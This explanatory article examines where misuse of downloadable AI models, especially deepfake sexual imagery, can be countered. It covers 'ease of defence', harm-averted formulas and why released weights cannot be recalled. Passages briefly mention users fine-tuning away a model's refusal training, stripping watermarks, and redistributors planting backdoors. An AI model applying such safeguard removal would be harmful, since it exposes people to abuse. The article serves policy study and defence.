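# Ease of defence and the limits of controlling downloadable AI models

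## How a downloadable model reaches its users and its victims

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Such models write text and computer code, translate, and generate pictures, and researchers, companies and hobbyists worldwide build on them. Some people misuse them to make sexual images of others without consent, commit fraud or attack computer systems. Once other people have copies of a model, its developer cannot recall them, so anyone trying to reduce the harm has to consider where to intervene along the whole route from developer to victim. One criterion for choosing where is "ease of defence", which is how readily new or improved defences can reduce the risk that a model adds.

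### What people download

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The developer ends up with a large file of numbers, and anyone with that file, the right software and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

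The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The developer then releases this general-purpose model, called the base model. Adapting it costs far less. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular purpose, such as medical note-taking or a minority language. The tailored model may be a complete copy with altered weights or a small add-on file that the user loads with the base model.

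The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's computers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and never receive the weights. Most developers of downloadable models publish only the weights, without the training data or code, and some attach licence conditions, though people often call these models "open source". Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models with weights, data and code all free of restrictions. For misuse, the most important step is making the weights downloadable, because a licence does little to stop someone willing to break it.

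*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where an open-weight model can run. The first is the user's own machine (local use), where no outside party sees the requests. The second is a machine rented from a general cloud company. The third is a dedicated hosting service, which loads the model itself and takes requests from visitors, who don't need to download anything. Such a service knows which models it is running and can refuse to run one. So someone else can still oversee the use of a model with public weights, as long as the user runs it on someone else's server.

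### One file, from developer to victim

A tailored model might, for example, generate pictures of one real woman. A company first publishes the weights of a general image generator. A hobbyist with no connection to the company collects photographs of the woman, fine-tunes the generator on them and uploads the add-on file to a hosting site, which stores models for download or runs them for visitors. A stranger downloads the file, makes sexual images of her at home and posts them on a social network. Such images are known in law and research as non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII.

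Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), searched two popular hosting sites and identified almost 35,000 downloadable models tailored to depict identifiable people. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and many of the listings indicated that the models were meant for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Making such a model could take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

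Several parties along this route could have stepped in, and each point where one could have done so is a control point. The first party is the developer, which can keep sexual material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, test how easily others can undo that training, or decide not to publish. The developer has nearly all of its control before release. Afterwards, it cannot see how people use the model or trace a case of abuse back to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

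The hosting site can ban tailored models of real people and delete the ones it finds, and the company that processes its payments can pressure it to do so. In May 2025 Civitai, the site that held most of the models in the count by Hawkins and his co-authors, lost its credit card processor (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month it banned models of real people, citing payment pressure and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). A second site, Tensor.Art, also under pressure from payment processors, introduced restrictions that it described as temporary (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). However, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models that Civitai had banned to Hugging Face, one of the most widely used general sites for sharing AI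 models (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

The user comes next, and almost nobody can reach them while they run the model locally. Misuse doesn't require rare skill, because the person who makes the images need not be the person who altered the model. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They stress that the tiers interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

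Platforms are the services where outputs or misuse tools reach people, such as social networks, search engines and app stores. They can take down images, close accounts and refuse to list apps without knowing which model produced an image. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends that app stores and similar services adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and set up systems for monitoring and reporting it. These measures are harder to apply on smaller platforms, anonymous platforms and encrypted messaging services.

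The woman in the pictures can report them, and a nonprofit, Stop NCII, coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. She can do very little in advance, which is peculiar to this kind of harm. By contrast, a company that fears intruders can patch its software and ask staff for a second proof of identity at login, and a laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

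Where the law allows it, police and prosecutors can pursue whoever made or spread the images. Kapoor and colleagues doubted how much new criminal laws would achieve while so much of the material moves through anonymous or encrypted channels. They also noted a concern that AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could overwhelm law enforcement.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, uses NCII as its worked example and warns that this chain is not linear. Some misuse involves no fine-tuning. Some companies occupy several positions, and a hosting site that runs models for visitors can watch for misuse much as an app developer can. With a closed model, one company may hold most of the positions. It can refuse a request, log it and suspend the account, which makes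 accountability simpler but also concentrates control. With an open-weight model, the same duties fall to separate organisations with different incentives, and each can assume that another has dealt with the problem.

### The five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues traced both the dangers and the attractions of open-weight models to five properties. (The 25 authors included employees of GitHub, Hugging Face and Meta, all companies with a stake in open models, though the paper states that the views are not necessarily their employers'.)

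A developer may try to restrict a downloadable model to certain users, but such limits are hard to enforce, as Meta found in March 2023 with its first LLaMA language model. Cost and a lack of skill still keep some people from using these models. The largest recent ones need so much hardware that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse them. By contrast, many prominent image generators run on a phone or a laptop.

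Users can compress a downloadable model to fit a smaller computer, cut parts out of it or fine-tune it on their own data. They can use the same methods to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Closed models have a version of this weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

When people run a model on their own hardware, their data stays there. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to another company, but a person who makes abusive images also sends no request that anyone could refuse or record. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag was probably somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to the tests.

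The developer cannot revoke access to a model once people have downloaded it. The developer can ask hosting sites to stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working, and anyone who has one can share it.

Monitoring is weak because the developer does not see requests by default, wherever the model runs. The developer might arrange some oversight with a dedicated hosting service, but it has no such partner when the model runs on a home computer.

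### What a restriction would cost

Those properties are also the reason people want open weights, so a measure that removes them for abusers tends to remove them for everybody.

Scientists perhaps have the clearest case for using downloadable models. Research on a model's inner workings often requires the weights. Replication often does too, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model if its developer retires it. Safety filters also interfere with some legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behaviour that include toxic speech. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that 44.0% of 2026 language-model papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. The second figure somewhat overstates reliance on open weights, because papers often include many models only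 to compare them. Weights also aren't enough for all research. Tracing a bias to its origin, for example, requires the training data, which few developers publish.

Privacy and cost matter to people well outside AI research. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) values open-weight models because they are cheap and, when run on local machines, send no data to a company. It also describes them as less useful for theoretical physics than the best closed models, and cites a common rule of thumb that they lag by six months to a year. Epoch AI measured a shorter lag on its index of general capability, an average of four months since January 2026. The two estimates may differ partly because the index measures benchmark scores rather than usefulness in particle theory.

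Open weights also let small firms compete with products built on models they could not have afforded to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million in rented computing at early 2024 prices, and leading systems now cost far more. This competition does not extend to the markets for chips and computing, which remain highly concentrated. But open weights have changed which countries supply the world's models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. A government that wants to restrict open weights is therefore dealing largely with developers abroad.

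Auditors, journalists and academics can also examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and testers can attack it with the same publicly available tools that an adversary would use. This access does not guarantee that anyone will do so, and weights reveal little about how the developer gathered its data. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems to find software flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers.

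Kapoor and colleagues also make a political argument, which is harder to quantify. The developer of a closed model decides alone what that model may do. Open weights let other people set different limits, but also let them remove the limits entirely.

### Where to act first

The control points differ in which harms they stop and which legitimate users they burden. Keeping a base model from the public would prevent people from building tailored models on it, but it would also take away the hospital's and the physicist's tools. Taking down an abusive image burdens almost no legitimate user, but someone has to find the image first, and by then the harm has begun. A hosting site's ban on tailored models of real people is between these two, because it leaves the base model available but takes effect before most of the images are made.

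The balance may also shift with the type of harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observed that a model is only one element of misuse risk. Causing serious harm often requires a series of tasks, some of which need physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. Existing controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a developer does to a model.

Kapoor and colleagues made ease of defence one of six steps in a framework for assessing such risks, but cautioned that finding the right control point does not by itself get the various actors to coordinate. When a developer, a hosting site, a platform and the target could each reduce the same harm, it is still unclear which should act first, and which harms justify trying to stop people from obtaining the weights at all.

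## What "ease of defence" means and how it ranks interventions

Kapoor and colleagues introduced ease of defence in February 2024 as one step in a procedure for working out how much misuse risk open-weight models add. They adapted the procedure from threat modelling, in which computer security engineers list who might attack a system, how they would do it and what obstacles they would face. They thought research on the dangers of open weights had been so contentious partly because each study examined a different part of the problem and made different assumptions.

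### The six steps

Spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email written to deceive one particular person, can illustrate the procedure.

1. Threat identification: who might attempt the misuse, how, and with what resources? A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service would use the same model differently.
2. Existing risk: how much of this harm happens without open-weight models? Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before language models could.
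3. Existing defences: what already protects people, from spam filters to criminal law?
4. Evidence of marginal risk: how much does the open-weight model add, given those risks and defences? If a spam filter catches phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them, it may absorb much of the increase.
5. Ease of defence: how readily could people build new defences, or improve old ones, to deal with what the model adds? The same technology may help, since a language model can also flag suspicious messages.
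6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what has to stay true for the conclusions to hold, such as the cost of running a model or the speed at which fraudsters adapt?

Kapoor and colleagues described the fifth step in a single paragraph. An earlier paper, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), gives more detail about what makes a defence easy. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They answered that this depends partly on whether an effective solution exists and how much it costs to spread it to everyone who needs it.

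Software flaws do well on both counts. A company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to its customers automatically. Locks do badly on the second count. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building. Social habits can be even harder to change. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't simply be given up. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to exploit such habits often, and so to be harder to defend against, on average, than software flaws.

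### How it differs from similar ideas

Ease of defence is about what protections people could add, which can differ a lot from existing defences, the protections already in place. For example, Civitai did not ban tailored models of real people until May 2025, but nothing technical had prevented it from doing so earlier.

Marginal risk is how much risk a model adds, and ease of defence is how much of that added risk people could remove. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI systems from one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, each new model can look safe while the total risk grows. If ten releases in a row each add 5%, the risk rises by 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging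 each open-weight release only against the previous one would be a slippery slope. Similar comparisons are common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The danger for ease of defence is that analysts will check only whether society can cope with another 5%, and not whether it can cope with the full 63%.

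Severity is how bad the harm is. A percentage increase alone is a poor measure of it. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, which kill many people, would be much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, which kill very few. A severe harm may be easy or hard to defend against, so an analyst needs to assess both severity and ease of defence.

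The concept of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines it informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. The paper's formal version uses a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. One measure of the balance is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success. If the defender has spent $3 million and the attacker needs $1 million to reach that level, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that other writers use the phrase to mean the extent of the damage or one side's power to coerce the other.

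Ease of defence is how easy it is to improve the defence further, whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. For example, an attacker who needs only one flaw has an advantage over a defender who has to deal with all of them, but any particular flaw may still be easy to fix.

Tractability is a broader idea that people use to choose between whole problems. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours defines its version as the share of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. Ease of defence covers only defences against the harm that a model adds. It is also more useful for comparing control points within one problem, because an analyst can assess the hosting site and the social network separately.

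### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked whether it dealt with each of the six steps fully, partly or not at all. Only a 2023 study of AI-generated CSAM by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff dealt fully with all six. It measured the existing problem, finding that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It also discussed several possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

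The other studies covered phishing, malware, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams and NCII. The first four received no credit for evidence of marginal risk. The disinformation study, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not examine the cost of maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators, which is probably higher than the cost of writing. On ease of defence, five of the six received partial credit, typically because they named a defence without estimating how much it would help. The biological weapons study received none because it offered no evidence that the legal liability and insurance it proposed would work.

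Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one, and some of these studies were not designed to compare open-weight models with anything else. The gaps mean only that the studies do not, on their own, show that open weights increased the risk. They do not show that the risk is low either. More than two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the risk of open-weight models relative to closed ones as unclear.

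### Two test cases

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps themselves to two misuses and reached nearly opposite results.

The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers and defenders had both done this for years with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Defenders also had other protections. Some companies paid outsiders to report flaws, and many used several layers of security so that one missed flaw would not expose everything.

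Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open-weight models. It was also unclear whether closed models were much safer. A developer can monitor requests to a closed model, but a criminal looking for a flaw and an engineer trying to fix one may send the same request. When the researchers showed a piece of faulty code to the closed model ChatGPT and the open-weight model Llama 2, both identified the problem.

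They concluded that the marginal risk was low and that several defences were available. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzing tool test more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, which helps them use automated analysis. This conclusion depended on the assumptions that defenders would still have better access to the best tools, that they would pay to use them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those are large assumptions, and models have become far more capable since February 2024.

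The second test case was digitally altered NCII. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older AI techniques to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image generators then allowed people without any skill to use models tailored to particular women, and to get around limits more easily than they could with a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, with real victims, and thought defence would be hard.

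They judged that keeping the base models from people was "generally not feasible", since ordinary devices can run many image generators. But they considered it feasible and warranted to act against the distribution of both models tailored for NCII and the images themselves.

This ordering is by feasibility and takes up only a few lines of a table. Kapoor and colleagues did not estimate how many images either measure would prevent, or how many people would find another way to make them.

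### From assessing risk to ranking measures

The framework was not designed to choose between measures, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged its limits. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the marginal risk, or to count what people lose when a developer withholds one. It deals with known threats, so it cannot account for dangers nobody has yet imagined. It also does not cover how developers, hosting sites and platforms would coordinate.

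Setting priorities requires an estimate of how much harm each measure would prevent. The following formula is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Kapoor and colleagues:

harm averted = H × s × c × (1 − d)

H is the harm per year, in any consistent unit. A share s of that harm passes through a control point, where a measure blocks a share c of what passes through. Displacement, d, is the share of the blocked misuse that succeeds by another route. The numbers below are hypothetical, with H set at 1,000.

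| Measure | s | c | d | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing base models | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 |
| Removing tailored models | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Removing images from platforms | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 280 |
| Removing base models, if displacement is lower | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 560 |

The harm averted by removing base models depends on displacement, the share of blocked misuse that continues with other copies. All of the misuse in the example depends on base models, and removing them blocks 800 of the 1,000 units of harm. If displacement is 95%, the measure averts only 40 units. If displacement were 30%, it would avert 560 and rank first. Removing base models averts more harm than removing images from platforms when displacement is below 65%.

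The other two measures are so close that a small error would reverse their order. If displacement for tailored models were 0.4 instead of 0.5, removing them would avert 288, more than platform removal. An analyst with real but uncertain figures should therefore treat the two as roughly equal.

Displacement is also closely related to marginal risk. If nearly everyone who loses access to one model can do the same thing with another, the first model added little risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a starting point for estimating H. It first estimates each part of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add.

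A fuller comparison would include cost, duration and the loss to lawful users:

net benefit = T × (harm averted − L) − K

Here T is the number of years for which the measure keeps working, L is the yearly loss to lawful users and K is the total cost of carrying it out. Suppose displacement for base models is 0.3 and platform removal causes no loss to lawful users. Other things being equal, removing base models would still rank below platform removal if it caused lawful users a loss of more than 280 a year. Duration can also change the ranking. A ban on tailored models that averts 240 a year for three years averts 720 in total, more than a base-model measure that averts 560 in its first year and then fails because copies have spread.

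These formulas put a hospital's loss of a useful tool and a woman's humiliation on the same scale. Someone has to make a moral judgement about how the two compare, which measurement can't settle.

### Where the criterion can mislead

A defence may be easy because it deals with the less serious part of a problem. Deleting an image from a social network limits its audience but does little for a woman whose blackmailer sends her the image privately and threatens to publish it. The same mistake can occur when comparing different harms. Improving a spam filter is easier than developing a vaccine against a new virus, but a government that ranked its work by ease alone would neglect pandemics. Multiplying by H corrects for this, as long as H reflects the severity of each case as well as the number of cases.

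Ease also depends on who is defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines what AI means for "trailing-edge" organisations, whose security lags behind. There are more software flaws than attackers can exploit, so attackers concentrate on targets likely to pay. Some poorly protected organisations may therefore have been safe only because attackers didn't think them worth the effort, and they would lose that protection if attacks took fewer resources. A large technology company can respond with its own AI tools and specialists, but a small clinic may have neither, so calling software flaws easy to defend against describes the company's position better than the clinic's.

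A defence may become easier or harder as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, and in both models extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While investment is low, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defence, much as Germany did in 1940, when France's fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border. With enough investment, the defender can close almost all the gaps. If AI lets both sides find many more software flaws, defenders might suffer for some time before they benefit. The models are idealised, though, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for missile defence.

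Attackers also adapt. The developers of Grover, a model built to study AI-written fake news, used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Defenders may have less time to prepare than they once did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Assessments of ease of defence should therefore state when they were made. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the acceptable level of risk depends partly on society's resilience at the time of release.

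Scoring measures one at a time undervalues those that work only in combination. An invisible mark that identifies an image as AI-generated prevents no harm by itself, but if it helped platforms raise their blocking rate from 0.7 to 0.9, platform removal in the example would avert 360 instead of 280. This combination suits closed models better because, as Tse and colleagues point out, people who run an open-weight model can strip out the marking. Adding the scores of measures that overlap overstates their combined effect. Removing both tailored models and images would avert about 453, rather than the 520 their scores add up to, if platforms still averted 28% of the remaining harm.

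Finally, a defence can look cheap because the victim does the work. A woman who has to search for images of herself, report them and check whether they have come back spends time that does not appear in any platform's budget. Shevlane and Dafoe raised a similar concern about the suggestion that researchers could warn the public about AI-written text. People would have to doubt more of what they read, which is tiring, and might start to doubt true information as well.

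The law can shift this burden. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. This gives banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud, which they are much better placed to do than their customers.

### When to restrict capabilities instead

Anderljung and Hazell focused instead on when society should restrict AI capabilities themselves, including who can obtain a model. They divided misuse into three stages, which they called the Misuse Chain. First someone acquires the capabilities they need, then the misuse causes harm, and finally other people respond, for example by prosecuting the offender.

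Measures at the later stages are usually more precise, because by then people can see what the user made and how they used it. A developer often cannot tell whether a question about breaking into a network came from a criminal or from a professional hired to test the network's security. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of the argument by the same two researchers, advises policymakers to prefer later measures where possible. It describes restrictions on capabilities as most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: later measures are not effective enough, the potential harm is especially large, and the restriction can target misuse without much effect on other users. Nuclear weapons meet the first two. Nobody can reliably defend a city against them, so governments try to stop them from spreading.

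To judge whether a measure does more good than harm, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents exceeds the benefit it destroys. Suppose there is one misuse for every 100 lawful uses, and each misuse does 50 times as much harm as a lawful use does good, so the value ratio is 0.5. Suppose also that a filter catches 26% of misuses and wrongly catches 9% of lawful uses, the rates OpenAI reported in 2023 for its detector of AI-written text. If the filter affects every case it catches equally, the targetedness ratio is about 2.9 and the product is about 1.4. The filter is only just worth having, and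 it misses almost three-quarters of the misuse.

This test counts the lawful users whom Kapoor and colleagues' framework leaves out, and it supports their view of tailored models. An application designed to make explicit images of any real person has so few legitimate uses that its value ratio is very high. Anderljung and Hazell list such applications among the capabilities that society should prefer did not exist. For spear phishing, they thought the most effective measures might come later in the chain, because a phishing email looks much like an ordinary marketing email while a model is writing it. For models that can predict new toxins, they favoured restrictions, because a chemical attack could happen almost anywhere and do severe harm.

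The two approaches lead to opposite recommendations when every defence is weak. Anderljung and Hazell treat the failure of later measures as a reason to restrict access to the model. Kapoor and colleagues argued that restricting access to image generators was not feasible, so people should work on the later stages, even though defence there was hard. The disagreement is largely about displacement, and Anderljung and Hazell's equation has no separate term for it. They did consider it when discussing toxins, and argued that reducing the number of people capable of causing harm would be worthwhile even if some got around the restriction. That argument is good if displacement is 30% but much weaker if it is 95%. The more precise restrictions they proposed, such as logging suspicious requests and limiting the accounts of people who repeatedly make them, also require the developer to keep control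 of the weights.

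## Why published weights that run on ordinary computers cannot be withdrawn

Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to keep open-weight image generators from people, because ordinary devices can run many of them. That reason is one part of a longer argument. To withdraw a model after release, someone would have to destroy the copies, disable them remotely or make their holders stop using them. Six premises together imply that nobody can:

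1. Copies of the weights are cheap and exact.
2. One surviving copy is enough to restart distribution.
3. Users own hardware that can run the model.
4. Users can remove built-in safeguards, and developers cannot force updates on them.
5. Nobody observes local use.
6. Legal orders stop at national borders and do not reach anonymous holders.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. The claim that ordinary computers are enough is false for the largest models, because almost nobody has the hardware to run them, at least for now.

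### Copying the file

Weights are numbers in a file, so a copy works as well as the original. A small language model compressed to 4 gigabytes (GB) takes a little over five minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a home connection.

Very large models take longer to download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026). Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing, measured the file at 1,560.94 GB, put it on four machines and checked every byte. At the same speed, the download would take about 35 hours, which might put off a curious hobbyist but would matter little to a company or an organised criminal group.

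A better objection is that withdrawal makes copies harder to trust. People who download a model from its developer's page have good reason to believe that the file is genuine. After a withdrawal, they would have to rely on strangers, who could have altered the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that when many parties modify and redistribute a model, any one of them can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. However, anyone who recorded the original file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, can confirm that a copy matches. Withdrawal therefore adds risk mainly for users who don't check their copies.

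### One surviving copy

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights for anyone to download by peer-to-peer sharing, in which users fetch pieces of a file from each other's computers rather than from a central server. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or helped people download them. The requests could remove particular pages, but not the copies that people already had.

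A simple calculation shows why deletion so rarely works. Suppose every hosting site has deleted a model, 1,000 people still hold it, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of uploading it again. The chance that a copy reappears is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%

To bring the chance of reappearance down to 5%, each holder's chance would have to fall to about 1 in 19,500. The chance of reappearance also falls with fewer holders, to about 39% with 100 and about 5% with 10. A developer that changes its mind within hours, or that has shared the weights with only a few partners, might therefore succeed in withdrawing them.

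The calculation assumes that holders decide independently, but they see the same news and face the same laws. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody wants to re-upload the model, perhaps because a better one has just come out, and a 10% chance that each holder has a 5% probability of re-uploading it. Each holder's overall chance of re-uploading is still 0.5%, but the chance that a copy reappears is only about 10%.

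Holders also differ in how likely they are to re-upload the model, which has the opposite effect and raises the chance that it reappears. If five of the 1,000 are certain to re-upload it and the other 995 never would, the average chance is still 0.5%, but the model is certain to reappear. Some holders do seem to be this committed, since users re-uploaded thousands of the tailored models that Civitai banned.

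Even under cautious assumptions, a popular model would be re-uploaded after it was withdrawn. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Fewer people and organisations than that have a copy, because one company's systems may download the same file repeatedly. But if a month's downloads came from only 100,000 people and organisations, and one in 10,000 of them would re-upload the model, there would still be about ten new sources.

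The licence can make re-uploading more likely too. Meta could object to copies of LLaMA because it had not given the public permission to share them. Many developers now give that permission in advance. The Chinese company Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 under the MIT License, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute it. Someone who re-uploads GLM-5.2 breaks no agreement, and Z.ai would have little basis for a takedown request if it regretted the release.

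This arithmetic does not measure how many people will find the copy. A file posted on an obscure forum counts as having reappeared, but most people who would have downloaded it from a well-known site will never see it.

### Fitting a model into a home computer

A copy is of little use to someone who can't run it. The main constraint is usually memory, because a computer can run a model quickly only if its fast memory holds the weights. The amount they take up is

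memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Each parameter is a single weight. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Users can round the weights so that each needs only 4 bits, which allows 16 values. Rounding usually makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces the memory it needs by three-quarters.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
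|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB |
| The same model, compressed | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB |
| Largest that fits on a 24 GB graphics card | 48 billion | 4 | 24 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 16 | 1,506 GB |
| GLM-5.2, compressed | 753 billion | 4 | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB |

The formula gives sizes close to those of real files. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives the size of GLM-5.2 as 1.51 terabytes (TB), or 1,510 GB. The Kimi K3 file that Hyperstack measured is about 11% larger than the formula predicts, probably because the format stores extra scaling numbers and keeps parts of the model at higher precision. A model also needs working memory for intermediate results and the text it is processing, so the practical limit for a 24 GB card is below 48 billion parameters.

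Many image generators fit easily on ordinary computers, which is why the argument is so strong for sexual deepfakes. Language models that fit on consumer hardware lag behind the world's best. The latest estimate of that lag in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, is 6 to 12 months, from August 2025. If that lag has held, a gaming card can now run models about as good as the world's best were at some point between December 2025 and June 2026.

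The data behind the estimate include some close matches. In July 2025 the South Korean company LG released a model with 32 billion parameters that scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1, then among the best models in the world, had scored 75% in December 2024. Stored at 4 bits per weight, the LG model's weights take up about 16 GB.

But a small model can be as good as an older, larger one at some things and much worse at others. In August 2025 the Chinese company Tencent released a model with 7 billion parameters that scored 60% on the same test, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Tencent's model scored 58% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77%. The lag for a particular misuse could therefore be well over a year.

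### Kimi K3 and the need for a data centre

Kimi K3 is the hardest case for the argument. Its weights would fill at least 66 graphics cards with 24 GB each, and even a server with eight specialised chips of 192 GB each would be slightly too small. Yotta Labs (2026) recommends several linked machines with roughly 2 TB of memory or more, and Northflank reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for serving the model to customers. Yotta Labs and Northflank both sell computing services, so they have an interest in discouraging people from running the model on their own hardware, but the memory arithmetic supports them.

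According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3 has 896 components called experts but activates only 16 at a time, so it uses 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). This design saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need different experts.

A patient user could leave most of the weights on a disk and load them as needed. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB. A drive that reads 5 GB per second would need more than 10 seconds to load them for a single token, so a 600-token answer would take about an hour and three-quarters. Keeping some experts in memory would shorten the wait. That speed would be useless to a fraudster who wants thousands of messages, but perhaps tolerable for someone who needs only a few answers.

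Most people who want to use Kimi K3 therefore depend on a cloud host. Although the file is public, governments can still control much of its use by regulating hosts. They could require a dedicated hosting service to check customers' identities, keep records or drop the model altogether.

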